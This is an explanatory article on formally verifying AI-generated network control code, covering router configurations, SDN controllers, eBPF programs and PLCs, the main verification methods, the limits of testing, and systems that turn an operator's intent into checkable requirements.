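# Formal verification of AI-generated code for network control

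## What network control code is and how formal methods check it

Network control code decides how data moves through a communication network or steers machines through messages sent over one. It runs in routers, operating system kernels, laptops and factory controllers. A mistake in it can cut off a service, open a firewall or overfill a tank. Until recently people wrote nearly all of this code, but large language models (LLMs) now write some of it, and their output tends to read well even when it is wrong. Formal verification is stricter than reading or testing the code because it proves mathematically that the code, or a model of it, meets a precise statement of what it must do on every input the statement covers.

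### The kinds of code

A network has a control plane, which computes routes, and a data plane, which forwards packets along those routes. Router configurations are the settings files that govern the control plane. The two lines below, for a Cisco router, accept a neighbour's route announcement if its address range is on a list of the customer's own ranges. The router rejects all other announcements by default.

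```
route-map FROM-CUSTOMER permit 10
 match ip address prefix-list CUSTOMER-ROUTES
```

In a software-defined network (SDN), a central program called the controller computes the forwarding rules and installs them in the switches. This fragment reroutes traffic after a link failure:

```
if link_is_down("s1", "s2"):
    install_rule("s1", destination="10.0.2.0/24", out_port=3)
```

Packet programs handle individual packets as they arrive. Linux has a mechanism for this, eBPF, which loads small programs into the kernel after an automatic safety check. Here the first line drops any packet too short to hold an Ethernet header, so that the second can read the header safely:

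```
if (data + sizeof(struct ethhdr) > data_end) return XDP_DROP;
if (eth->h_proto != htons(ETH_P_IP)) return XDP_PASS;
```

A congestion control algorithm is the rule by which a sender decides how fast to send. The classic rule adjusts a window, the number of packets that may be on their way without an acknowledgement:

```
on acknowledgement:  window = window + 1 / window
on packet loss:      window = window / 2
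```

Protocol software carries out the message exchanges that two machines have agreed on. In TCP, the protocol under most web traffic, a client that has asked for a connection and receives the server's consent confirms it and treats the connection as open:

```
if state == SYN_SENT and segment.syn and segment.ack:
    send(ACK); state = ESTABLISHED
```

Then there is the code that runs physical equipment. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads its sensors, computes and writes its outputs, over and over. This program keeps a tank between two levels:

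```
IF Level > 80.0 THEN InletValve := FALSE; END_IF;
IF Level < 20.0 THEN InletValve := TRUE;  END_IF;
```

A feedback controller computes a continuous correction from the measured state of the machine. If the measurements or commands travel over a network, the loop is a networked control system. Du and Chan (2026) point out in *Large Language Models in the Loop* that the machine's stability then also depends on delays, lost packets and the rounding of transmitted values. The controller below keeps using the last measurement when a packet is missing.

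```
if packet_arrived: x = received_measurement
u = -K * x
```

### How AI systems write it

In the simplest arrangement, a user describes the desired behaviour in one prompt and accepts the code the model returns. *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025) adds a check. GPT-4 writes one piece of a Cisco route filter or access list, another call to GPT-4 turns the same request into a formal specification, and the configuration analyser Batfish compares the two. After repeated failures, the task goes back to the user. Because GPT-4 writes both the configuration and the specification, the check will miss any misreading of the request that appears in both.

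An agent with tools can revise its code over several rounds. In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025), the agent submits a candidate configuration to a program that builds the target network in software containers, applies the configuration, and tests interfaces, neighbour relations and reachability. Each failure is reported in the next prompt. If a neighbour is missing, for example, the prompt tells the agent to define one. The loop stops the first time a candidate passes, but a pass covers only the connections the program tested. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025) points out that validation by simulation lacks the formal guarantees of static verification, which analyses the code without running it. Evolutionary search, which keeps the best-scoring candidates and has a model vary them, usually relies on simulation too.

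Any of these generators can work with a formal checker instead. In a counterexample-guided loop, the checker returns a counterexample, meaning a concrete input or run on which the property fails, and the generator uses it to try again.

### What a proof refers to

A very small function is enough to fix the vocabulary. A network card sorts incoming packets into eight queues, numbered 0 to 7, and picks the queue from a hash, a number computed from the packet's addresses:

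```
int pick_queue(int hash) {
    return hash % 8;
}
```

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the code must do. Here, it is that the result lies between 0 and 7 for every 32-bit integer `hash`. The hash is part of the environment, which is everything the code does not control. For larger programs, the environment includes link failures, route announcements from outside the network, delays and packet loss.

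The function violates its specification. C rounds integer division towards zero, so a remainder can be negative. GNU's *Division and Remainder* gives `-16 % 3` as −1. A hash of −1 therefore yields queue −1, and the program that uses it reads memory outside its table of queues. A programmer who tests only positive hashes will miss this error. Declaring `hash` as an unsigned integer fixes it.

A safety property, such as "the index never leaves 0 to 7", requires that something bad never happens, and a single finite run can refute it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every waiting packet eventually leaves its queue. No finite run can refute that, because the packet might still leave later. Proving a liveness property normally requires an assumption about the environment, such as that the link does not stay down forever.

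A sound verifier never accepts code that violates the property it checks. It may reject correct code, but accepting wrong code is the more dangerous error. Checkers in real use have had faults that could make them accept wrong code. Khalili (2026), in *bpf/validate*, fixed one in DPDK, a toolkit for processing packets outside the kernel. DPDK's eBPF checker applied the rules for signed numbers to unsigned division, so it could derive a negative value where the processor computes a positive one. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'bpf-fixes'* lists a similar fix to an unsound rule for the OR instruction.

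The checker is thus part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. The trusted base also includes the compiler, the hardware and the specification. In *Assistants, Not Architects*, Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro, then a frontier model, specify the properties and requirements of 11 software systems, and compared the result with an expert's. The model got 20 properties wrong and missed 22, although its specifications of datacenter hardware matched the expert's almost perfectly. A valid proof that code satisfies one of the wrong properties would not show that the code is correct.

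Proofs about whole networks also depend on a network model, which is a formal description of how routers, links or queues behave. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) distinguishes two uses of such models. Data-plane verification checks a network's existing forwarding behaviour, and control-plane verification checks that a configuration will produce forwarding behaviour that meets the operator's intent. Hè (2026), in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, measured how much the model matters. Hè's system, TypoNet, uses an LLM to translate a network's records into logical rules. A second component tries to refute each rule with evidence from the network, and a solver answers questions using the rules that were not refuted. On an emulated network of 515 devices, the finished rules agreed with 97.4% of the behaviour held back for testing. Agreement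 fell to 41% when the second component was switched off, although the solver would have reasoned just as correctly from those bad rules. The second component also caught 48 of 50 planted errors.

### Five families of method

**SMT solving.** An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be true, and gives an example if it can. The user, or more often a tool, encodes the code and the negation of the property, so that the question becomes whether any hash gives a bad index:

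```
(declare-const hash (_ BitVec 32))
(define-fun q () (_ BitVec 32) (bvsrem hash #x00000008))
(assert (or (bvslt q #x00000000) (bvsgt q #x00000007)))
(check-sat)
```

Here `bvsrem` is the signed remainder on 32-bit words, the same operation as in C. The solver returns `sat`, meaning that a bad hash exists, and can print an example such as −1. With the unsigned remainder it returns `unsat`, meaning that no bad hash exists. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard for these tools, also allows `unknown`, for when the solver runs out of time or memory or its method is incomplete for that class of formula. Once the encoding is written, the solver runs without human help, taking milliseconds here and possibly hours for large formulas with much multiplication. Relying on the result means trusting a large program, but some solvers can print a proof for a separate program to check. SMTInterpol's *RESOLUTE*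 is a proof format designed to be simple enough for such a checker.

**Model checking** explores all reachable states of a system model to see whether a property ever fails. It takes the property and a model with states and transitions, which someone writes or a tool extracts from the code, and returns either confirmation or a run that leads to the failure. For `pick_queue`, the model is a loop in which the environment supplies any hash, and the failing run is one step long. The method is worth the effort when a program keeps state between packets. Suppose a programmer replaces the hash with a shared counter that goes up by one for each packet and returns to 0 when it equals 8. This is safe on one processor core, but with two, both may add one to a counter at 7 before either compares it with 8. The counter is then at 9, both comparisons fail, and it keeps climbing. A model checker finds this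 failure because it tries every such ordering. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components, so the result may be "don't know", either because the checker runs out of memory or because it confirms the property only for runs up to a certain length.

**Abstract interpretation** runs a program on sets of possible values, such as intervals, instead of single values. It needs no annotations and is fast enough for Linux to use it each time someone loads an eBPF program. For each register, the kernel's *eBPF verifier* tracks the smallest and largest possible values and which bits are known. Under the rules in a kernel patch by Tang, when a number may be positive or negative, its signed remainder by 8 lies between −7 and 7. That interval extends beyond 0 to 7, so an analysis with these rules rejects `pick_queue`. It accepts the unsigned version, for which it computes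 0 to 7. The analysis also rejects code when it cannot determine whether the code is safe, and the programmer cannot always tell whether a rejection means the code is unsafe. For example, before the patch was merged in January 2026, the verifier treated every remainder as unbounded and rejected a safe program that picked an element of a six-byte array with `x % 6` (Linux kernel change log, branch v7.0.13, 2026).

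**Deductive verification** turns annotated code into logical formulas, called proof obligations, that together imply the code meets its specification. Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in for this purpose. The annotations are a precondition (what callers must guarantee), a postcondition (what the function guarantees in return) and, for each loop, an invariant that holds on every pass. In *Euclidean division*, Filliâtre annotates a 1969 program by Tony Hoare that divides *a* by *b* through repeated subtraction. With *b* = 8, its remainder *r* is the queue index. The program starts with *q* = 0 and *r* = *a*, and while *r* ≥ *b* it adds 1 to *q* and subtracts *b* from *r*. The invariant is *qb* + *r* = *a* and 0 ≤ *r*.

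- At the start the invariant reads 0·*b* + *a* = *a* and 0 ≤ *a*, which holds because the precondition demands 0 ≤ *a*.
- Each pass preserves it, since (*q* + 1)*b* + (*r* − *b*) = *qb* + *r*, and *r* − *b* is not negative when *r* ≥ *b*.
- The loop ends only when *r* < *b*, so the result satisfies 0 ≤ *r* < *b*. It does end, because *r* shrinks on every pass and cannot go below zero.

Without the precondition, the first obligation fails for *a* = −1, the same input that breaks `pick_queue`. An SMT solver usually proves the obligations, while people put their effort into writing the annotations, especially the invariants. A "don't know" result means that the solver could not settle an obligation. The code may be wrong, or an invariant may only be too weak.

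**Proof assistants** are programs such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle in which a small trusted core checks every step of a proof. They can express nearly any property that mathematics can, and they ask the most of whoever writes the proof. The queue property takes one line in Lean:

```
theorem in_range (h : Int) : 0 ≤ h % 8 ∧ h % 8 < 8 := by omega
```

Lean accepts this theorem, but the C function still returns −1 because the two languages define `%` differently. In Lean's *Init.Data.Int.DivMod.Basic*, the remainder of an integer division by a nonzero number is never negative, so `-12 % 7` equals 2, where C gives −5. Lean took this convention from SMT-LIB, which uses it for unbounded integers, so a careless SMT encoding would also hide the bug. Lean has a second operation, `tmod`, that behaves like C, and with it the statement is false and no proof exists. But a failed proof attempt looks the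 same whether the theorem is false or just hard to prove, so it is a proof assistant's equivalent of "don't know". Some steps need little human work. In March 2026, Sun (2026) posted a proof about a routine of the eBPF verifier that relies mainly on `bv_decide`, an automatic Lean procedure for fixed-width numbers, but cautioned that such a proof "does not provide much insight" to a reader.

### Which method fits which code

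The choice of method depends mostly on how much state the code carries and how much of its environment the property involves. Packet programs should load quickly and without annotations, which favors abstract interpretation. Model checking suits controllers that react to events in any order. There are several approaches for router configurations. According to *Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025), Batfish translates device configurations into Datalog, a language of logical rules, derives the data plane from them, and checks its reachability and fault tolerance. *CB-VER* (2026), which verifies a control plane module by module, cites work that encodes routing protocols for an SMT solver and work that runs them on abstract routes. Verifying a feedback controller usually means finding a certificate. This can be a Lyapunov function, an energy-like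 quantity that keeps falling until the machine settles, or a barrier function, which shows that the machine never leaves a safe region. Du and Chan find the strongest guarantees where an LLM writes the controller offline and engineers verify it before it runs the machine.

| Kind of code | Methods that fit | Strongest property usually proved |
|---|---|---|
| Router configurations | SMT solving, abstract interpretation, Datalog analysis | Reachability or isolation for all route announcements and a limited number of link failures in the model |
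| SDN controllers | Model checking, deductive verification, proof assistants | No forwarding loop or forbidden path, in any order of events |
| Packet programs in the kernel | Abstract interpretation, with SMT solving for what the program computes | Memory safety and termination |
| Congestion control algorithms | SMT solving | A floor on throughput or a ceiling on delay for every behaviour of a network model, often over a limited time |
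| Protocol software | Model checking for the design, deductive verification and proof assistants for the code | Every run of the code follows the protocol's specification |
| PLC programs | Model checking, SMT solving | No unsafe output in any cycle |
| Feedback controllers over a network | Lyapunov and barrier certificates, checked by SMT solvers or proof assistants | Stability and confinement to a safe region, for delays and losses up to a stated bound |

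## What passing tests shows and what a proof adds

A test runs the code on one input and compares the result with the correct one. If they differ, either the code or the test is wrong. If they match, the code handled that input correctly once, and any wider claim needs an argument about the untested inputs. That argument can be statistical if the tests are a random sample of the inputs, or exhaustive if they cover every case that matters.

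### What 300 passes show

Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs, and a tester draws 300 inputs independently at random. The probability that all 300 pass is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 0.049 for *p* = 1%. A program that fails on 1% or more of its inputs would therefore pass all 300 tests less than one time in 20, so 300 passes show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the 95% bound is about 3 divided by the number of passes, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication. Showing the same 1% bound with 99% confidence takes 458 passes, according to the textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017).

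A failure rate of 1% is poor by the standards of network code. At that rate, a router that forwards a million packets a second would mishandle 10,000 every second. Demonstrating much lower rates soon takes an impractical amount of testing. To show that a controller fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs, because they would require far too much testing.

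The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the probability of generating a test case must equal the probability of meeting it in real operation. The queue-picking function from the previous section returns a negative index for most negative hashes. If the test traffic produces only positive hashes, the function passes all 300 tests, and would pass however many more were run. If the hashes in operation are spread evenly over all 32-bit integers, half of them are negative. An eighth of those are multiples of 8 and cause no error, so the function fails on 7 packets in 16.

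An attacker's inputs also differ from ordinary traffic. If a program mishandles one value of a 32-bit field, a random test packet has about a one in four billion chance of containing that value, but an attacker who has found it can put it in every packet. Good testers also depart from ordinary traffic on purpose. In an example from *Is Parallel Programming Hard*, a targeted test raises a bug's failure rate from 1% to 30%, which cuts the number of runs needed from 458 to 13, but its passes no longer measure how often the program fails in normal use.

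A further problem with AI-generated code is that the generator often produces candidates until one passes the tests. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the similar case of developers who have already tuned a system to pass a test that allows no failures. Suppose every candidate program fails on 2% of inputs, each on different ones. A single candidate passes 300 random tests with probability 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.002. A search through 1,000 such candidates has a 90% chance of finding at least one that passes, but its true failure rate is still 2%, twice the supposed bound of 1%. The remedy is to test only the final candidate on a fresh sample of tests that the generator has not seen.

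### Counting link failures

Some sets of cases are small enough to test in full. A network with 40 links has 821 states in which at most two links have failed: one with no failures, 40 with one and 780 with two. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* reports a median time of 6.5 seconds for one round of generating and testing a configuration. At that rate, a tester could run all 821 cases in about an hour and a half. But each link can be up or down independently of the others, so the network has 2⁴⁰ possible states, or about 10¹², and testing them all at the same rate would take about 226,000 years.

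How many failure combinations need checking depends on the property. A reachability requirement has to limit the number of failures, because no configuration can keep two sites connected when every link between them is down. For that requirement, the 821 cases may be the right set to check. A requirement that the guest network never reaches the payroll server should hold in all 10¹² combinations, because an unusual set of failures can push traffic onto a path that bypasses the firewall.

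A proof can cover every case without running them one by one. An SMT solver can represent each link by a variable that is true if the link works and false if it has failed, then search for an assignment that breaks the property. If the requirement limits failures to two, the solver adds the constraint that at most two variables are false. Model checkers reduce the work by treating equivalent cases as one. *Plankton* (2019), a model checker for network configurations, groups devices that play the same role and explores the failure of only one link from each group of equivalent links. If ten access switches each connect to the same four core switches, and the switches at each level are interchangeable for the traffic in question, checking the failure of one link can cover all 40.

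Even the 821 test runs are exhaustive only with respect to links. Each run uses one set of route announcements from outside and one order of messages between routers. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which separate networks use to exchange routes, a different message order can sometimes leave the routers with different routes. A proof can also cover other announcements and message orders, if the network model includes them.

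### How AI-written network code does under test

Most measurements of AI-written network code are tests. *Trust, But Verify* (Soares, Franco and colleagues, 2025) tested controllers for software-defined networks written by ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and BlackBox.ai. The controllers had to perform one of three tasks: deliver packets between all hosts, block pings between even-numbered and odd-numbered hosts, or act as a firewall. Each tool received a short prompt and a more detailed one for each task, and the researchers ran the resulting 24 controllers on four small emulated networks. Seventeen worked without changes to the code, six worked after fixes, and one, a firewall from BlackBox.ai, never worked. The 17 include controllers that were correct only after the researchers reworded an ambiguous prompt that three of the four tools had misread.

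The first task required so little that a controller could pass without learning where any host is. Copilot's version never learns this and sends every packet out of every port. It passed on all four networks because the intended recipient does get each packet, even though other hosts receive it too. It would have failed within a few packets if the task had also required that, once a host has sent something, traffic addressed to that host leave through one port only. Four networks is also a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random from all the networks on which someone might use the controller, four passes would only put an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate.

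Politis (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, gave the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Le Chat the same prompt and a diagram of six Cisco routers in two networks joined by BGP. Politis pasted the answers into emulated routers and counted how many of the six remote address ranges appeared in each routing table. With ChatGPT's configurations, every router had all six. With Gemini's, the two border routers had all six, but the other four routers had only two because the border routers never passed on the routes they had learned from the neighbouring network. With Le Chat's, every router had one.

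This is weak evidence about the chatbots because it rests on one network, one prompt and one answer from each. The score also cannot penalise a configuration for adding a route that should not be there, because it is defined on the assumption that this never happens. Nor does it measure which path a route takes.

The "verifier" in the GraphCue system runs each candidate configuration in an emulated network, so it is a test in the terms used here. Of 628 cases, 54.0% passed within five attempts and 88.2% within 20. Without GraphCue's retrieval of a similar, already validated network as an example, 71.8% passed within 20 attempts. Because the agent sees each failure and tries again, these figures measure how soon it satisfies a particular set of tests, not how many of the accepted configurations are correct.

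Hidden tests avoid that problem. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents 480 configuration tasks on emulated networks and ran tests the agents had never seen. The best agent, built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 96.1% of the tests on average but passed every test on only 85.2% of the tasks. Liu and colleagues caution that a configuration may pass every test and still cause damage. They test for unwanted behaviour only when the task explicitly prohibits it, so a configuration could pass while leaking routes to a network that should not receive them.

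Broader checks give lower scores, partly because they catch repairs that break something else. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* asks models to repair faulty configurations and uses Batfish to compute the resulting forwarding behaviour. It then checks reachability, isolation and other properties for every router and destination range, on average 12,700 properties per network. GPT-5.2, the best of nine models, fully repaired 25.5% of the 231 cases. A repair did not count if it broke anything that had worked before. The tasks are harder than NetConfArena's, with up to eight simultaneous faults and no chance for the model to try its repair on a running network, so the gap between NetConfArena's 85% and this 25.5% does not isolate the effect of the stricter check.

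*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) isolates what passing tests can miss in general software. Claude Opus 4.8 was given 500 real issues in Python projects to fix, and its patches passed all hidden tests on 85.0% of them. Automated auditors then looked for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the known correct one. They found such inputs for nearly a third of the passing patches, so only 58.2% of the 500 issues had a patch that passed both the tests and the audit. Some of the differences may concern behaviour that the issue left open, so a third is probably an upper estimate of the share with real errors.

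Ma and colleagues also gave the model a correct formal specification and required a proof. On average over three verification tools, 95.1% of the patches passed the tests, and 94.2% both passed and came with verified code. When they gave the model the requirement in structured English instead, 97.8% passed the tests but only 80.0% passed the audit. The proofs apply to a version of each patch written in the verifier's own language or a restricted form of Python, and language models judged whether that version matched the patch, so the proofs do not fully establish that the running program is correct. The result still suggests that a correct formal requirement catches most of the errors that tests miss. Testing has also missed a memory error in generated packet-processing code.

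### Checks that refute without proving

Some checks fall between a handful of tests and a full proof. They take less work than a proof and look for a condition, chosen by the designer, that every correct answer must meet. *Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, 2026) describes Touchstone, a system built around such checks, in which small language models do network tasks on an operator's own machines. An answer that fails the check must be wrong, but one that passes isn't necessarily correct, because wrong answers may also meet the condition.

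One task is to translate a request such as "Traffic originating from barcelona can reach the subnet 100.0.9.0/24" into a formal rule. The check requires every place and address range in the output to appear in the request, and the number of rules to roughly match the number of requirements. This rejects a translation that includes a made-up subnet or omits half of the request. But if the request gives Barcelona access to one subnet and Geneva access to another, a translation that swaps the two subnets passes, because the names and the count are still correct.

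Another task is to decide whether a set of requirements contradicts itself. The check parses each sentence into a pair of place and subnet, and reports a conflict if the same pair appears as both reachable and unreachable. A model that answers "no conflict" when the check reports one is certainly wrong. If the check finds no conflict, the requirements may still contain one that it missed.

Log parsing turns a log line into a template by replacing its variable parts, such as addresses and port numbers, with wildcards. A template passes the check if it can regenerate the original line. This is a weak condition because a template with only a single wildcard can regenerate any line.

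Touchstone runs seven models with one to eight billion parameters. It weights their answers by each model's accuracy on a small development set, applies the check, and keeps the answer if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise it sends the task to GPT-5.5 along with the evidence from the failed check. The false-accept rate in the table is the share of wrong answers among those the check accepted.

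| Task | Condition checked | False-accept rate | Touchstone's accuracy | GPT-5.5 alone | Sent to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict detection | No pair both reachable and unreachable | 0.0% | 98.6% | 100% | 16% |
| Intent translation | Names come from the request, and the rule count roughly matches | 5.6% | 93.8% | 99.2% | 17% |
| Log parsing, HDFS | Template regenerates the line | 14.4% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 7% |
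| Log parsing, OpenSSH | Template regenerates the line | 27.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 37% |
| Log parsing, Proxifier | Template regenerates the line | 30.0% | 87.7% | 91.7% | 42% |
| Routing code (8 problems) | Code passes the test cases | Not reported | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Telecommunications questions | None available | None | 78.2% | 84.2% | 16% |

The zero for conflict detection applies only to the check; the whole system still got 7 of 500 answers wrong. Where the check finds no contradiction, Touchstone relies on agreement among the models. On OpenSSH logs, by contrast, the check let many wrong templates through, but voting and frequent use of GPT-5.5 made up for it. On the telecommunications questions, for which no check exists, seven models together scored 78.2%, hardly better than the 78.0% of the best one alone. Masood and Nofal conclude that operators should keep a task on local models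 only when it allows a precise check that takes little compute.

Their false-accept rates may not apply to other models, because the rate depends on the model as well as the check. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only half are correct, about 33% of the accepted answers are wrong. An operator who changes the model therefore has to measure the rate again.

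A sound verifier doesn't accept code that violates its specification, as tests can, but it rejects some correct code. The two therefore combine well in a counterexample-guided loop, where tests reject most bad candidates in milliseconds and the verifier decides on the rest.

### Where tests do better

So far, people have built the network models behind such proofs by hand. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) notes that the maintainers of Batfish have spent a decade adding support for vendors and protocols and tracking down undocumented behaviour in router software. Emulation runs the vendor's own software instead of a model, so it covers every feature the software supports and gives the exact result for one concrete environment. *Aether* (2026), which describes a system for validating network changes, finds that emulation catches vendor-specific behaviour that model-based tools miss,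 but that it needs more computing power and time.

Tests also reveal errors that nobody thought to rule out in the specification. A configuration that drops all traffic provably keeps the guest network away from the payroll server, but the first ping between two office computers will fail. In agent-written protocol software, only a test against another implementation caught a wrong key derivation.

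Well-tested code may have few errors left for a proof to find. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large verification effort found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability, and attributes this to Rust's existing tests and an interpreter that detects invalid memory use. The effort did find wrong results in some processor-specific operations and several incorrect safety comments. Its main product is a guarantee that, for each verified function, certain classes of memory error cannot occur on any input the proof covers.

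CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, shows where testing is still necessary after a proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviewed CompCert's known bugs and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the unverified last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. The paper recommends checking CompCert's description of the assembly language against the actual processor, which requires testing.

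*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes a formal specification for a distributed system that keeps several servers in agreement. Writing the specification and comparing it with the code exposed many bugs that extensive testing had missed. But the code also contained bugs that could not be found by checking the specification alone. Trace validation, which records what the real program does and checks whether the specification allows it, worked better.

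### What each result licenses

Suppose an agent proposes a new configuration for the 40-link network. One failed test is reason enough to send it back. If 300 connections sampled from live traffic all work, and the agent never saw those tests, the operator can justify a trial in a part of the network where one bad connection in a hundred would do little harm and someone can quickly undo the change. The tests don't show whether the configuration can handle an attacker's traffic or a pair of link failures that happens once a year.

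If every tested destination stays reachable in all 821 failure cases, the configuration tolerates any two link failures under the outside routes used in the tests, at least for the order of messages that occurred. A requirement that must hold whatever the neighbouring networks announce, such as the isolation of the payroll server, needs a proof. The proof covers every announcement and failure in the model, but it doesn't cover router behaviour that the model gets wrong. The operator should therefore also run the proved configuration on the vendor's software in several environments. If the software behaves differently from the model, the operator should correct the model before relying on the proof.

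## Turning an operator's intention into a checkable requirement

A verifier checks code against a specification, but an operator usually starts with a sentence such as "block guest traffic to the payment servers". Someone has to turn that sentence into a specification before verification can begin. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that the completeness of the specification limits end-to-end verification more than the power of the verifier does.

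### One sentence, three requirements

Suppose guest devices have addresses in a set G and the payment servers have addresses in a set P. The sentence then has at least three reasonable formal readings:

```
A: drop if src in G and dst in P
B: drop if (src in G and dst in P) or (src in P and dst in G)
C: drop if src in G and dst in P and the packet opens a connection
```

A shop might have put its card terminals on the guest Wi-Fi, with a payment server that regularly connects to them to send updates. The three readings treat its packets differently:

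| Packet | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest's laptop opens a connection to a payment server | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| A payment server opens a connection to a card terminal | Forward | Drop | Forward |
| The terminal replies to the server | Drop | Drop | Forward |

Updates work only under reading C. Under A, the server's first packet reaches the terminal, but the terminal's reply never gets back to the server. The most obvious test, in which a guest's laptop tries to reach a payment server, gives the same result under all three readings, so it can't show which one the code implements. As *VeriTrans* (2026) points out, several logically distinct formulas can fit one description, and choosing between them generally takes domain knowledge or human judgment.

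### Astrogator: a requirement the user can read

Astrogator, a research system first described in 2025, has the user make that choice by reading and confirming the formal requirement. It checks LLM-written programs for Ansible, a tool administrators use to configure many remote machines from a central machine, the controller.

Ansible requests can be as ambiguous as the guest rule. "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean a copy within the remote machine, from the controller to the remote machine, or from the remote machine to the controller. Astrogator's developers meant a copy within the remote machine, but all six LLMs they tried wrote only programs that copy from the controller, possibly because Ansible's copy command does so by default.

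In Astrogator, the requirement is a formal query in a small language that resembles English. For example, `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"` specifies the file's current and new locations. An LLM could draft the query, but the user has to confirm it, because only the user knows what they meant.

Users can only confirm what they understand. Few people know that Debian's package for the Python library numpy is called `python3-numpy`, so a query containing this name would be hard for them to judge. The query is written as `install numpy` instead, and a hand-built knowledge base supplies package names, file paths and similar facts for each operating system. These facts become part of the trusted base.

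Astrogator then translates both the query and the program into a simple language for describing changes to a machine, and runs each with a symbolic interpreter. The interpreter starts with no information about the machine, so it uses a symbol for any unknown value the program reads, such as a file's owner. When the program checks whether a file exists, the interpreter follows both branches and records the assumption behind each. The result is a list of cases, each with its assumptions about the starting state and the changes the program makes.

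For every case in the query, Astrogator looks for a case in the program with compatible assumptions and all the required changes. It compares changes rather than final states, because otherwise a program could satisfy "create this file" by assuming the file already exists. The program may also do more than the query requires, such as installing Git before using it to download code. Astrogator can list any extra actions and assumptions for the user to approve.

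In the developers' evaluation, each of the six LLMs wrote ten programs for each of 21 tasks. Of the 1,260 programs, 334 were correct, as judged mainly by tests on virtual machines. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). Of the 347 programs it accepted, 70 (20%) were incorrect.

Most of the wrongly rejected programs failed because the knowledge base stores a single answer where several are valid. For one task it lists only the line `LC_ALL=C`, so `LC_ALL="C"` is rejected even though it works equally well.

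Of the 70 wrongly accepted programs, 49 came from a single task, copying a file within the remote machine. The typical program copied the file from the controller instead, which would work only if the controller had a file with the right contents at that path. Astrogator reported this assumption, so a careful user could have caught most of these errors, but the evaluation accepted every program that matched the query without anyone reviewing the reported assumptions.

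Seven other programs always overwrote a file or restarted a machine, although the request was to do so only under a condition. The query covered only the case where the condition held, so Astrogator treated the unwanted action as a permitted extra.

The developers wrote all 21 queries by hand, so the 83% and 92% don't account for errors that could occur when an LLM drafts the wrong query or a user approves it.

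### Clarify: where a new rule belongs

A requirement can be clear by itself and become ambiguous once it joins an existing configuration. Routers read an access list from top to bottom and apply the first rule that matches a packet, so the effect of a new rule depends on its position. Suppose a router has this list:

```
10 permit tcp 10.20.7.0 0.0.0.255 any eq 443
20 permit ip any any
```

Rule 10 lets the card terminals, whose addresses begin with 10.20.7, make secure web connections to any destination. Rule 20 allows everything else. The operator now asks to block guest traffic to the payment servers, settles on reading A, and gets a correct new rule that covers all guest addresses (10.20.x.x) and all payment servers (10.50.1.x):

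```
deny ip 10.20.0.0 0.0.255.255 10.50.1.0 0.0.0.255
```

A packet from terminal 10.20.7.5 to port 443 of server 10.50.1.10 matches both rule 10 and the new rule. A packet from the laptop 10.20.3.8 to the same port matches the new rule and rule 20.

| Position of the new rule | Terminal's packet | Laptop's packet |
|---|---|---|
| Above rule 10 | Drop | Drop |
| Between rules 10 and 20 | Forward | Drop |
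| Below rule 20 | Forward | Forward |

The last position makes the new rule useless, but the operator could want either of the others. The right choice depends on whether the terminals are an exception, and the request doesn't mention them. Even a perfect LLM couldn't infer the answer from the request and the list.

*Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis* (Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) presents Clarify, which asks the user to resolve ambiguity. Clarify first generates the new rule in isolation, using the GPT-4 and Batfish loop described earlier, and the user checks the formal specification. Batfish then compares versions of the full rule list that place the new rule in different positions, and finds a packet or route that they treat differently. Clarify shows the user this example with the possible outcomes, and the user picks the outcome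 they want.

For the list above, the first question could be whether the router should drop or forward the terminal's packet. If the answer is "drop", the new rule goes to the top. Otherwise, a second question about the laptop's packet determines its position. For longer lists, the algorithm collects the existing rules that overlap with the new one and starts with a question about the middle one. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining positions, so a new rule that overlaps with 100 others would need at most seven questions.

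The method assumes that some position for the rule gives the behaviour the user wants. An operator who wanted to block the terminals but not the laptops would find no such position and would need a different rule. Mondal and colleagues also warn that adding several rules one at a time can fail even when a correct arrangement exists.

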